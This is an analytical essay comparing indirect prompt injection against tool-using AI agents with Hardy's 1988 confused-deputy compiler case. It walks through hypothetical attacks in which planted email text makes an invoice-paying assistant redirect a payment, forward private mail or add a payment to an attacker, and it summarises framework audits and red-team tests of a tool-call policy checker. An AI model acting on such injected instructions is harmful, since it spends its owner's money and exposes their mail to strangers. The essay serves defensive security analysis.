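# Prompt injection and the classic confused deputy: what changes when the attacker supplies the task

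## The compiler case and prompt injection: what the attacker controls in each

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions to do something its requester had no right to do. The term dates from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler that destroyed a company's billing records because a user had given it the name of the billing file. Prompt injection is a much newer attack that targets software built around large language models. An attacker plants text in a web page, an email or a document, the text ends up in the model's input, and the software acts on it as if its user had made the request.

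Security writers often explain prompt injection by comparing it to the classic confused deputy. In both, a program uses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Hardy's compiler wrote debugging output as its programmers had designed it to, and the attacker changed only where that output went. With a language model, text in the input can change the task itself. People disagree about how much this difference matters. Some consider prompt injection the same failure in new software, some a worse form of it, and others a different but related failure.

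### Hardy's compiler

Hardy, then senior architect at Key Logic, calls the story "nearly true". The events took place around 1977 at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Its operating system protected files much as Unix does.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff had also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX named STAT, a name written into the compiler's own code. The staff gave the compiler a "home files license" so that it could write there no matter who ran it. This license let a program write to the files in its home directory, which for the compiler was SYSX.

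SYSX also held the company's billing information, in a file named BILL. One user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the home files license and opened the file. The debugging output then overwrote the billing information. Hardy doesn't say why the user did this, and the mechanism doesn't depend on the reason.

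Hardy first asks who was to blame. It was not the code that wrote the output, because the file name it received didn't show who was entitled to do what. Refusing any file outside the user's own directory would have blocked users who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. The programmers could not have written a check for SYSX, because that name did not exist when they wrote the code, and somebody with legitimate access to SYSX might well want output there. Refusing only BILL would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected, and the programmers would have had to revise the compiler each time a new one appeared.

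The compiler's code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written. It became wrong when the staff gave the compiler its license, although nobody had changed that code. To foresee the danger, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and Hardy adds that even then it is not clear what they should have done. Changing the operating system's rules also caused problems. Every clause that let programs open files in a new class of situation made a hole in programs that had been secure, and every restriction broke programs that people were using legitimately. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions under which a program could open a file, they took fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

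### "No way of expressing these intents"

Hardy traces the fundamental problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler had the authority of the user who ran it, an arrangement that Hardy notes also makes Trojan horses possible. The rest of its authority came from the home files license. The compiler needed the license to write statistics and the user's authority to write debugging output, but Hardy writes that it "had no way of expressing these intents".

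Each of the compiler's writes had a definite purpose. One part of the code wrote statistics, another wrote debugging output, and a programmer could point to either and explain what it was for. The programmers fixed those purposes when they wrote the compiler, and no user could alter them by running it. But the compiler had no way to tell the operating system which purpose a write served. Its request contained only a file name and the fact that it was a write, so the operating system allowed it under a license that existed for the statistics. The confusion in "confused deputy" was between two authorities, not about the compiler's task.

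Tymshare's first fix was a new system call that let a program "switch hats", that is, choose which of its two authorities to use for a request. The compiler could now ask to open the debugging file on the user's authority alone, so a request for BILL would fail because the user had no right to that file. This fixed the compiler but did not generalise, because some of Tymshare's other applications needed more than two authorities, and because the new call did not cover the separate mechanisms that controlled access to things other than files. The fix also required changes throughout the system.

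Hardy warns in a parenthesis that anyone who tries to solve the problem by other means should remember that STAT needs protection too. If Tymshare had narrowed the compiler's license to cover only STAT, BILL would have been safe. But a user could still have named STAT as the file for debugging output, and the compiler would have overwritten the statistics using a permission it needed. Cutting a deputy's permissions to the minimum therefore reduces the damage but does not remove the confusion.

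### Designation, authority and capabilities

Hardy saw it as a sign of poor design that one mechanism told the compiler which file to write and another authorised the writing. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) described this problem in the terms that most later writers use, designation and authority. Designation means identifying a resource, for example by giving a file name, and authority is the power to act on it. An ordinary file system handles the two separately. The user supplies a name, and the system looks up the permission in a list that it keeps with the file.

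They call the kind of permission behind the compiler's mistake ambient authority, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone entitled to pass. A Unix program opens a file this way, presenting no credential with its request. A program that never selects an authority cannot reserve different authorities for different purposes.

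A capability puts designation and authority back together in an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. (In writing about AI, "capability" more often means something a model can do, which is unrelated.) The nearest familiar object is probably the Unix file descriptor, the handle a program receives when it opens a file. Miller and colleagues call file descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities.

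In Hardy's remedy, the staff give the compiler a capability for STAT when they install it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. The compiler writes statistics through the first capability and debugging output through the second, and it never handles a file name. If the same user tries again to write to BILL, the attempt fails because the user has no right to write to that file and so has no capability for it to hand over. Typing the name doesn't help, because a name no longer carries any permission. The user cannot direct the output to STAT either, because only the compiler holds that capability. Nobody has to add a check to the compiler or revise it when new files appear in SYSX.

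This also answers the complaint about intents. Whenever the compiler writes, it has to pick a capability, which identifies the authority the write relies on. The system call for switching hats offered a choice between two authorities, whereas capabilities provide one for each resource, including resources that are not files. Key Logic built an operating system, KeyKOS, on this principle. Hardy reports an early fear that capabilities would take up most of the storage, but says the finished systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists because capabilities had replaced so many other mechanisms.

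In Miller and colleagues' retelling, the compiler has permission to write to BILL because it stores billing information there. They acknowledge in a footnote that this simplifies the story, but hold that for the confused deputy problem "the point is the same". The remedy is the same, but the change alters what went wrong. Hardy's compiler had no need to write to BILL and could do so only because its license was too broad. The compiler in the retelling needs BILL for its work and, as Miller and colleagues put it, uses its authority "for the wrong purpose", so narrowing its permissions would not have protected the file.

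They also note that removing ambient authority makes it possible to write a deputy that nobody can confuse, but does not guarantee it. A program can still go wrong if it tries each authority it holds until one works, so it must keep track of which authority belongs to which purpose. A compiler can do this through careful programming, but it is much harder for software that receives its purposes as text while it is running.

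### How an agent reads and acts

An agent, in the current sense, is a program that lets a language model choose actions and then carries them out. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Michael Bolin (2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent, and other agents work in much the same way. The program first assembles a prompt, which is the model's input text. It contains the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The program converts the prompt into tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model produces more tokens in reply. The program converts these back into text, which is either an answer for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool, the program executes the request, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model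 again. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls. Researchers call a common version of this pattern ReAct, for reasoning and acting.

Two features of the loop matter for the comparison with the compiler. The first is where the permissions sit. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude, states, "The model never runs anything on its own". The model outputs a structured request with a tool's name and the values to use, and other software runs the operation. The program around the model therefore holds the mail password and the bank login, but the model's output determines what the program does with them, so the deputy is the model and the program together. A bank that receives a payment request from an agent sees a valid login, an account number and an amount. It can judge the purpose of the payment about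 as well as Tymshare's operating system could judge the purpose of a write.

The other feature is that instructions and fetched material share one input. The prompt does have some structure. In Bolin's account, each item of the initial prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have. In Anthropic's interface, the output of a tool run by the developer's application is returned in a user message, in a block marked as a tool result. These labels can affect the model's output, but they are themselves input to the same model. The operating system checked permissions for a file name, whereas no separate mechanism enforces these labels. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the whole prompt as "glued together into a sequence of tokens", so models cannot reliably tell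 how important an instruction is from its source. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, goes further and says that inside a model there are no data or instructions, only a prediction of the next token.

### What prompt injection does to the loop

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 for the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in one prompt. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In defining the term, David C attributes the mistake to developers, who join their own instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt and then treat the model's response as though a robust boundary separated the two.

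In direct prompt injection, as *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) defines it, the adversarial instructions are in input that goes straight to the model, such as a user's message. In indirect prompt injection, they are in outside content that the agent later takes in, such as a web page, an email, a retrieved record or a tool response. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) credits the definition of the indirect form to Greshake and colleagues. The comparison with Hardy's compiler concerns the indirect form, which is what "prompt injection" means here unless qualified. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to it: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for the user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The source has no legitimate authority to direct the agent, but its text does so anyway. The text may affect which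 tool the model selects, what values it passes to the tool, or how it interprets the results of earlier calls.

These effects are of different kinds, and Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, give a compact notation for the difference. Write $I$ for the instructions, $D_T$ for data the agent can trust (such as the sender field that a mail service fills in) and $D_U$ for data it cannot (such as the body of the email). The attacker can add text $D_A$ to the untrusted part only. Instruction injection succeeds when

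$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U)).$$

The bars mean that one text sits inside another. In words, the model's output is almost what it would have been if the attacker's text had stood among the instructions. The agent then performs the attacker's task. What they call agent data injection succeeds when

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U)).$$

Here the agent treats the attacker's text as trusted data. Its instructions are unchanged, and it still performs the user's task, but with information the attacker chose.

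Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for web agents in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*. In control-flow hijacking, the attacker makes the agent take actions outside its task, which they compare to running arbitrary code inside somebody else's program. In outcome manipulation, the attacker influences the result without changing the task, which they compare to altering a value that an existing program will use. In their example, a user wants a watch from a well-known brand and the agent buys a copy from a less reputable one.

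We can call the compiler case resource substitution, because the attacker changed only which resource the deputy used. In task substitution, the attacker replaces the agent's task or adds to it.

### An assistant told to pay an invoice

Suppose the owner of a small business has an assistant of this kind, with tools for reading and sending mail and making payments. The owner tells it to pay a supplier's latest invoice. The assistant has to search the mailbox, open the right message, read the amount and account number, and call the payment tool. It does all this with the owner's access to the mailbox and the bank account.

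The example is plausible. Arzu Abbasova describes a nearly identical one in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank. In it, a very small firm's agent settles routine invoices below £1,000, and a fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that directs the agent to new bank details. That case is hypothetical, but in October 2026 Sublime Security, which sells email protection, reported an invoice-fraud campaign that had added prompt injection aimed at email agents.

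In case A, the attacker changes the account number on the invoice. The assistant finds the invoice the owner meant, reads the number and makes one payment to the attacker's account.

Case A is resource substitution however the attacker brings it about, but whether it is also prompt injection depends on the method. A false number may be enough without any instruction, and a human bookkeeper could fall for it too. Piet and colleagues leave such deception out of their threat model because it exploits nothing specific to the model or the agent. They exclude fake praise for the second-best pair of headphones but include a review containing an instruction to ignore the user's budget. In RUSI's version, the fraudster uses an instruction, so the attack is prompt injection, though it still only changes the payee.

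In RUSI's discussion of liability, Abbasova distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from a wider discretion to select recipients. The owner designates the account in advance under the narrower arrangement, but under the wider one the account number comes from the invoice, so whoever wrote the invoice chooses the account, and the assistant's standing permission to pay covers it. The assistant then combines ambient authority with a designation from an untrusted party, as the compiler did with BILL.

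In case B, a message in the mailbox contains text that makes the assistant forward private mail to an outsider. Willison points out that this is easy when an agent can read email, since an attacker can simply write to the mailbox. Paying an invoice does not involve forwarding mail, so the assistant is doing something the owner never asked for. It may also pay the invoice correctly, which leaves the owner no obvious reason to look further. Piet and colleagues describe the same pattern with an agent asked to summarise product reviews. One review contains an attacker's instructions, and the agent puts an item in the shopping cart. The shop's software would treat the call as valid, even though it violates the user's task.

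In case C, the text makes the assistant add a second payment, to the attacker. This is also task substitution, but unlike in case B, the assistant uses only powers the task requires. It has to read mail to find the invoice, and it has to be able to pay. Withholding the tool for sending mail would have blocked the forwarding in case B but not the extra payment in case C. Similarly, a narrower license in Hardy's example would have protected BILL but left STAT exposed.

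Case C also makes agents harder to test. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a paper on combining defences, points out that a file update the user requested and a file change the attacker wanted both go through a tool that can modify data. Testers therefore cannot tell from a log of tool calls alone whose task each call served. The paper's evaluation separately records whether the attacker's exact goal was achieved, whether the agent completed the user's task, and which calls changed something in the outside world.

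### The four cases side by side

| Case | Who invokes the deputy | What the attacker supplies | Whose permission the deputy uses | Does the deputy's purpose survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy's compiler | The attacker, as an ordinary user | A file name | The compiler's own, from its home files license | Yes. It writes debugging output to the file the user named |
| A: changed account number | The owner | An account number | The owner's, for payments | Yes. It pays the invoice, into the wrong account |
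| B: forwarded mail | The owner | A further task, to forward private mail | The owner's, for the mailbox | No. Forwarding mail has no place in the task |
| C: second payment | The owner | A further task, to pay the attacker | The owner's, for payments, which the task needs | In part. It pays the invoice and also makes a payment nobody asked for |

Case A is the closest to the compiler, but the match is imperfect. The person who exploited the compiler also ran it, whereas the assistant's attacker never runs the assistant and only has to leave text where it will find it while working for its owner. The permissions therefore differ too. The compiler served the user who invoked it by using its own license against the company that had installed it. The assistant uses its owner's permissions against the owner, on behalf of a stranger.

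Hardy's remedy, capabilities, limits an attack to what the invoker can hand over. This limited the attacker in the compiler case, because the attacker was the invoker. In prompt injection, the invoker is the assistant's owner, who has every right to the money and the mail, so how much protection capabilities still give is a separate question.

The table's last column depends on how narrowly a purpose is described. If the assistant's purpose is to make payments for the owner, case C leaves it intact. If its purpose is to pay this supplier's latest invoice, case C adds something that does not belong. The question hardly arises with the compiler, because its purposes were in code that anybody at Tymshare could have read and no user could change. The assistant's purpose for the afternoon is a sentence in a prompt, in the same sequence of tokens as the supplier's email and whatever else the mailbox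 contains. Every tool request the model produces depends on that whole sequence.

Suppose the assistant had what the compiler lacked, a way to declare the purpose of each action to the system that carries it out. In case A, it would declare that it was paying the supplier's invoice, which would be true but incomplete. The bank could compare the account number with one the owner had verified earlier. In case B, the assistant might declare, just as accurately, that it was forwarding the mail to its intended recipient, but the attacker would have supplied that purpose.

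## The view that prompt injection is an ordinary confused deputy

Many security writers think it makes little difference who supplied the purpose. Hardy's user got BILL overwritten by supplying a file name, and the attacker in case B gets the owner's mail by supplying a paragraph of English. In both cases a program used its authority at the direction of someone who lacked it, which is what matters on this view.

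This view is attractive because, if it is right, engineers can make progress on prompt injection without waiting for better models. Nobody has found a way to make language models reliably ignore instructions in the text they read, but engineers have decades of experience in limiting what programs may do.

### From SQL injection to the confused deputy

Early explanations of prompt injection relied on a comparison with SQL injection. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, uses this comparison throughout and never mentions confused deputies. In its main example, a prompt asks a model to translate text into French. The text contains an instruction to ignore that request and print a boast, and the model does so. The attacker has changed the task, but the program has used no permission that the attacker lacked.

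The earliest text to connect the two ideas appears to be Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, published in April 2023, when developers had begun to give models tools. Willison imagines an email that asks an assistant called Marvin to delete all its owner's mail. He quotes Wikipedia's definition of a confused deputy and says it describes "the most dangerous form of prompt injection". That wording allows for milder forms, such as an injection that makes a model output a boast instead of a translation.

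The security researcher Johann Rehberger took up the comparison the same year on the blog Embrace The Red. *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* warns that plugins, which let ChatGPT call outside services, cannot blindly trust the calls they receive, "due to ChatGPT being a confused deputy". A post from the security firm WithSecure describes two ways to turn an agent into a confused deputy. An attacker can forge observations, so that the agent acts on false information, or make the model request actions of the attacker's choosing. This division is close to the one between resource substitution and task substitution, but WithSecure treats both as cases of the confused deputy.

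Some writers treat prompt injection as the cause and the confused deputy as the effect. Rehberger later described an "AI Kill Chain", which Willison's *The Summer of Johann* reports as prompt injection leading to a confused deputy, which then enables automatic tool use. Quarkslab's *Agentic AI the confused deputy problem* similarly calls injection "just an attack vector, not the root cause". In December 2025, David C's post for the NCSC recommended comparing prompt injection to a confused deputy rather than to SQL injection, though with a qualification that makes it a different view. In 2026 an opinion piece in SC Media argued that Microsoft's patch for an injection flaw in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, had closed one route for stealing data but not fixed an underlying problem that was "38 years old".

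Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, go further and call indirect prompt injection the confused deputy "in the original sense". Their October paper compares agents with operating systems, one mechanism at a time. They find that 65 of the 116 mechanisms in operating-system textbooks have no counterpart inside an agent, and that most of those 65 are protections. They conclude that addressing prompt injection requires the protections that agents lack, not a new theory.

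One of their experiments fits Hardy's story well. They tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that a file write refused by the file tool could still go through the shell. This was possible because the whole process had the authority to write files, but only the file tool applied the check. This is ambient authority much as Miller and colleagues describe it.

The phrase "in the original sense" is less accurate. Li and colleagues explain it as a process that holds the user's authority and is induced by untrusted input to use it. In Hardy's case, the compiler did the damage with its own license, not its user's authority. In the same passage, they call prompt injection control-flow hijacking, but nobody hijacked the compiler's control flow. Their method makes this difference easy to miss because they treat the model and its input as the agent's processor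 and study only the software around it. That is a reasonable way to look for missing protections, but it leaves out the model and its input, where the attacker changes the task.

### Gallo's four conditions

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, a paper from July, gives the view an exact definition. A privilege is a pair $(o, r)$ of an operation and a resource, such as writing and BILL, and $Priv(p)$ is the set of privileges that a principal $p$ holds. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user $U$, a deputy $D$ and a privilege $(o, r)$ such that:

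1. $(o, r) \notin Priv(U)$, so the user lacks the privilege;
2. $(o, r) \in Priv(D)$, so the deputy has it;
3. $U$ sends a request to $D$;
4. as a consequence of the request, $D$ executes $(o, r)$.

Gallo says the definition depends "only on the mismatch of authority and causality". It doesn't mention file names or whether the deputy kept its original purpose. If all four conditions hold, an attack that replaces the deputy's task is as much a confused deputy attack as one that redirects its output.

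| Condition | Hardy's compiler | Case B: forwarded mail |
|---|---|---|
| The requester lacks the privilege | The user may not write to BILL | The attacker may not read or forward the owner's mail |
| The deputy has it | The home files license covers BILL | The assistant can read and send mail as the owner |
| The requester sends the deputy a request | The user runs the compiler and names BILL | Doubtful. The attacker emails the owner, and the assistant finds the message while looking for an invoice |
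| The deputy acts as a consequence | Debugging output overwrites BILL | The assistant forwards the mail |

### Who sent the request?

The third condition is even harder to meet when the attacker's text is on a web page. The page's author publishes it and may never learn which agents read it. Gallo describes a request as a message between executors, the entities that carry out the steps of a computation, and the page's author carries out none of the agent's steps. The owner did send a request, but treating the owner as the requester fails the first condition, because the owner has the right to forward the mail. Read literally, the definition covers the compiler but not case B.

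One reply is that the requester is whoever caused the action. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) arrange the parties in layers in their September review, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, with the human user at Layer 0 and the tools at Layer 4. Emails and web pages come in through the tools. When an injection succeeds, this content carries the user's Layer 0 authority, but in their words "the effective initiator is the attacker".

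Cross-site request forgery, an older attack on web browsers, is a precedent for this reading. A web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, such as a bank, and the browser attaches the visitor's login. Security writers commonly class this attack as a confused deputy problem, even though the page's author never calls the browser, which fetches the page itself. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* gives a similar term, "Plugin Request Forgery", as another name for the confused deputy problem in agents.

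If causing an action counts as requesting it, as this reply assumes, the third condition adds almost nothing to the fourth. A supplier who prints a false account number on an invoice would then have sent the assistant a request, even if the document contains no instruction. People who hold the view may accept that, since they care about who gained the use of whose authority. Surapani and colleagues, however, are a little more cautious than Li and colleagues and call prompt injection "a confused-deputy variant".

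They also argue that an attack's severity depends on the authority the agent has at the time, and that an ingenious prompt does no more damage than a crude one that works. Training a model to resist injected text lowers the success rate, but even a success rate of a few percent is too high for irreversible actions because the attacker can try again. They therefore want a deterministic check on authority, with text-based defences as an extra layer. But they write that constraining authority without tracking the influence of untrusted content deals with only part of the cause.

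Gallo's own discussion of prompt injection takes another route. In it, a user asks an agent to summarise a document that contains instructions to delete files. Gallo treats the user as the origin of the request and compares the agent's actions with the privileges the user selected for that request, rather than with everything the user may do. Gallo writes this selection as $C_0$, a subset of $Priv(U)$, and requires that each later step carry no more authority than the one before:

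$$C_{i+1} \subseteq C_i.$$

If $C_0$ contains only permission to summarise the document, no later step in that chain can validly delete a file, even if the user has the right to delete files on other occasions. Gallo's later and narrower definition of a confused deputy uses $C_0$ in this way, and also requires the request to designate the target.

For the assistant, this gives a sensible answer in case B. The owner asked it to pay an invoice, so $C_0$ would include reading the mailbox and making a payment but not forwarding mail, and the system would refuse to forward anything. In case C the answer depends on how somebody wrote $C_0$. The second payment is invalid if $C_0$ allows only a payment to this supplier's account, but it is a valid continuation of the owner's request if $C_0$ allows payments in general. Gallo also leaves open how to prevent a manipulated agent from presenting an action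 caused by a request as its own business, like the compiler's statistics.

Quarkslab instead calls the tool the deputy and the model the "brain" that decides whether to call it. The model is then the requester, and it does send requests. This seems to be the cleanest way to satisfy the third condition, because the software that runs the tools has one job, to execute well-formed calls, and no email changes that job. The software receives the name of a tool and some values, much as the compiler received a file name. The attacker changes the task only on the requester's side.

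But the first condition then requires a rule about what the model may request. The owner's permissions don't supply one, because they allow mail forwarding whether or not the owner wants it. Somebody has to write the rule, and something other than the model has to enforce it.

### An audit of three agent frameworks

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, looked for such a rule in software that developers use to build agents. The June audit takes it for granted that attackers can steer a model and asks what the surrounding software does next. Once the model has produced a tool call, does the software check the actual values in it against a policy before running it, and refuse anything the policy doesn't allow? The audit covered the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, of LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's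 payment services. ("Capability" in the paper's title means a tool that the developer has made available to the model, not the unforgeable reference in Hardy's remedy.)

All three control which tools the model can call, and none has the check by default. LangChain looks up the tool by name, in common cases validates the form of the input, and runs the tool. A developer can add a human approval step. LlamaIndex checks that a tool with the requested name exists and passes it the model's values. If no such tool exists, LlamaIndex returns a message saying so to the model but raises no security alert. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions, and the developer's access key can carry further limits. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the amount, customer and redirect address the model supplied. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's remote servers, which may do more.

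Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the consequence by connecting LangChain to a mock merchant system and feeding it a fixed model output, a call to change the merchant's payout account to one labelled as the attacker's. LangChain's default code ran the call, and the mock system recorded the new account. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and its tools. ScopeGate blocked it because its list of verified accounts contained only the merchant's own. A companion demonstration with LlamaIndex reproduced the default behaviour.

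ScopeGate puts each tool call through a fixed series of checks. The tool must appear in the policy, and any restricted value, such as an account number, must be on the list for that field. A payment must be a finite amount below a ceiling. If the policy requires it, the call must also come with a key that guards against repeated execution. ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error. The operator writes the policy and keeps it where the model cannot change or influence it, because injected text that corrupted a call could also corrupt a policy written by the model. With this separation, injected text can still alter the account number in a call, but it cannot add that number to the list.

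Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 prepared attempts to get an unauthorised call past it, using invisible characters, look-alike letters, malformed amounts and similar tricks. None succeeded, though the tests had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number". In a second test, the language model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and received ScopeGate's reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised calls that GLM-5.2 produced. Of the other attempts, nine were malformed and two were legitimate calls, which ScopeGate allowed. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate control test.

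The LangChain demonstration supports this view because it contains no prompt injection. Mellafe Zuvic fixed the model's output in advance. Regardless of how the call arose, the default code misused the merchant's authority and ScopeGate stopped it. Mellafe Zuvic notes that a backdoor hidden in a model's weights could lead to the same call, which ScopeGate would also refuse. How the attacker steered the model therefore matters little to someone designing this kind of check.

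It doesn't follow that the failures are the same. The payout call replaces one account with another, which is resource substitution, as in Hardy's case. The policy forbade all 48 prepared attempts and all 29 adaptive ones, so the results measure how well ScopeGate enforces its policy, not how much harm an attacker could do with permitted calls.

Suppose the business owner's assistant ran behind ScopeGate. In case C, the payment to the attacker would fail because the attacker's account would not be on the list. But injected text could also make the assistant pay an approved supplier who is owed nothing, and ScopeGate would allow this if the amount were below the ceiling and the call carried the required key. In case B, ScopeGate would protect the owner from a stranger only if the owner let the assistant write only to a few known addresses. Otherwise, ScopeGate would have no list to check.

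A tighter policy would help, but the policy cannot come from the model's output and must stay the same throughout a conversation. It defines what the assistant may do in general, but doesn't record that the owner asked for one invoice to be paid that afternoon. Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges this limit, writing that "Containment is not cure".

### The Instagram accounts

A case from 2026 fits Gallo's definition more easily than case B does. In March, Meta announced an AI assistant to help Facebook and Instagram users with account problems. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) describes, citing 404 Media, how attackers used the assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts. They used a VPN to appear to be in the account owner's region, then asked the chatbot to change the account's email address.

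Meta confirmed the breach in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. The letter says that outsiders exploited a vulnerability, which Meta discovered on 31 May, in its AI-assisted account recovery system, High Touch Support. According to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*, the attacks began on 17 April and coincided with the hacking of several prominent accounts, including that of the Obama White House. Meta put the number of people affected at 20,225. According to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*, the true figure may be lower because the accounts' rightful owners may have made some of the password resets.

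*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) quotes Meta's breach notice, which says that the AI tool "functioned as intended" but that a bug in "a separate code path" kept the system from checking whether the email address in the request matched the one on file. The system therefore sent password reset links to addresses that the attackers controlled. The attack worked on accounts without two-factor authentication. News reports, by contrast, said that the attackers had tricked the chatbot.

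All four of Gallo's conditions hold here. The attackers had no right to reset the passwords, the recovery system could reset them, the attackers sent it requests, and it carried them out. In some ways the case is closer to Hardy's than the invoice examples are, because the attackers invoked the deputy themselves and it used permissions its own company had given it. Its purpose also stayed the same, since it was supposed to help people recover accounts and the attackers supplied only the account and an email address.

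The case is good evidence that a system that includes a chatbot can still be an ordinary confused deputy, but it is poor evidence about prompt injection. Nobody hid instructions in material that the chatbot fetched for another user, and if Meta's explanation is right, nobody had to override the chatbot's instructions. The missing check was also simple, because Meta already had the correct email address for each account. When mail is forwarded in case B, the mail service has no comparable record of what the owner asked the assistant to do.

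## The view that it is a confused deputy that cannot be cured

Meta could repair its recovery system by adding the missing check. In the December 2025 post for the NCSC, David C argues that developers cannot repair a language model in the same way, and proposes that they view prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy" rather than as a kind of code injection. On this view, engineers can remove the flaw in a classic confused deputy, but a model's confusion comes from how it works, so they can only make attacks rarer or less harmful.

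### Why SQL injection had a cure

David C criticises the comparison with SQL injection that gave prompt injection its name. Suppose a program looks up invoices by supplier, pasting whatever the user types between quotation marks in a database command. If the user types a quotation mark followed by another command, the quotation mark ends the supplier's name and the database runs the added command. A parameterised query prevents this by having the program send the command with a placeholder for the name, and send the name separately. The database determines what the command does before it handles the name, so it can compare the name with those in its table but can never run it.

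This works because a database already handles commands and values differently. A language model has no built-in separation for developers to enforce. They can train it to favour instructions over data that resembles instructions, mark untrusted passages, or scan for attacks, but David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted in Willison (2025), add that attackers can copy the developers' marks and claim that their own text takes priority.

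Parameterised queries, the cure for SQL injection, don't stop every misuse. A user who types another supplier's name still gets that supplier's invoices unless something else checks the user's rights. The queries prevent task substitution but not resource substitution, so the attacker, like Hardy's user, can supply only a name. Nobody has found a way to impose the same limit on text in a model's prompt.

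Developers may not always want to stop a model from following instructions in the data it reads. A database never needs to treat a supplier's name as a command, but the owner of an assistant may want it to follow a colleague's to-do list. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) argues that natural language has no equivalent of the parameterised query because models are useful for their ability to follow instructions in ordinary language, and attackers exploit that same ability.

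David C also points to the history of SQL injection, which is nearly 30 years old. Attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches had pushed developers towards better defaults, even though the cure was simple. Developers are now building language models into most kinds of application, and David C expects a similar wave of breaches if they ignore prompt injection, which probably has no cure.

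### The model and the system around it

The phrase "inherently confusable deputy" conflates the claim that nobody can make the model immune to injected text with the claim that nobody can make the system around the model safe. The deputy is the model and the program together, so the first claim could be true even if the second is false.

Mathematical work from 2026 supports the first claim, with limits. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider a detector that sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether trusted or untrusted text produced it. If both are equally likely, the lowest error rate any detector can reach is

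$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - TV(P_{trusted}, P_{untrusted})\bigr).$$

Here $TV$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions of representations. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap, and the detector can be perfect only when it is 1. At the model's input the distributions must overlap, because the word "pay" becomes the same vector whether the owner or an attacker wrote it. Deeper in the model, representations also reflect a word's position and context, and Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions still overlap but do not prove it. Their result also sets no minimum error rate, so it rules out a guarantee but still allows a model that fails once in a billion attempts.

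The security property in their theorem requires that decisions such as whether to call a tool stay the same when someone rewrites untrusted text without changing its meaning, for example by encoding it in base64. This is narrower than immunity to prompt injection, because a model that forwarded the owner's mail whenever an email told it to, in any encoding, would satisfy it. The theorem is therefore more relevant to disguised attacks than to plain ones.

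Pant and colleagues exclude systems in which something outside the model decides whether a tool call may proceed. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) is similarly limited to wrappers that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. It proves that a wrapper cannot make every output safe if it treats similar prompts similarly and leaves safe prompts unchanged. Such a wrapper must let at least one borderline prompt through unchanged. The proof does not cover systems that can refuse a prompt. Neither result, then, counts against the possibility of a safe system around an unsafe model.

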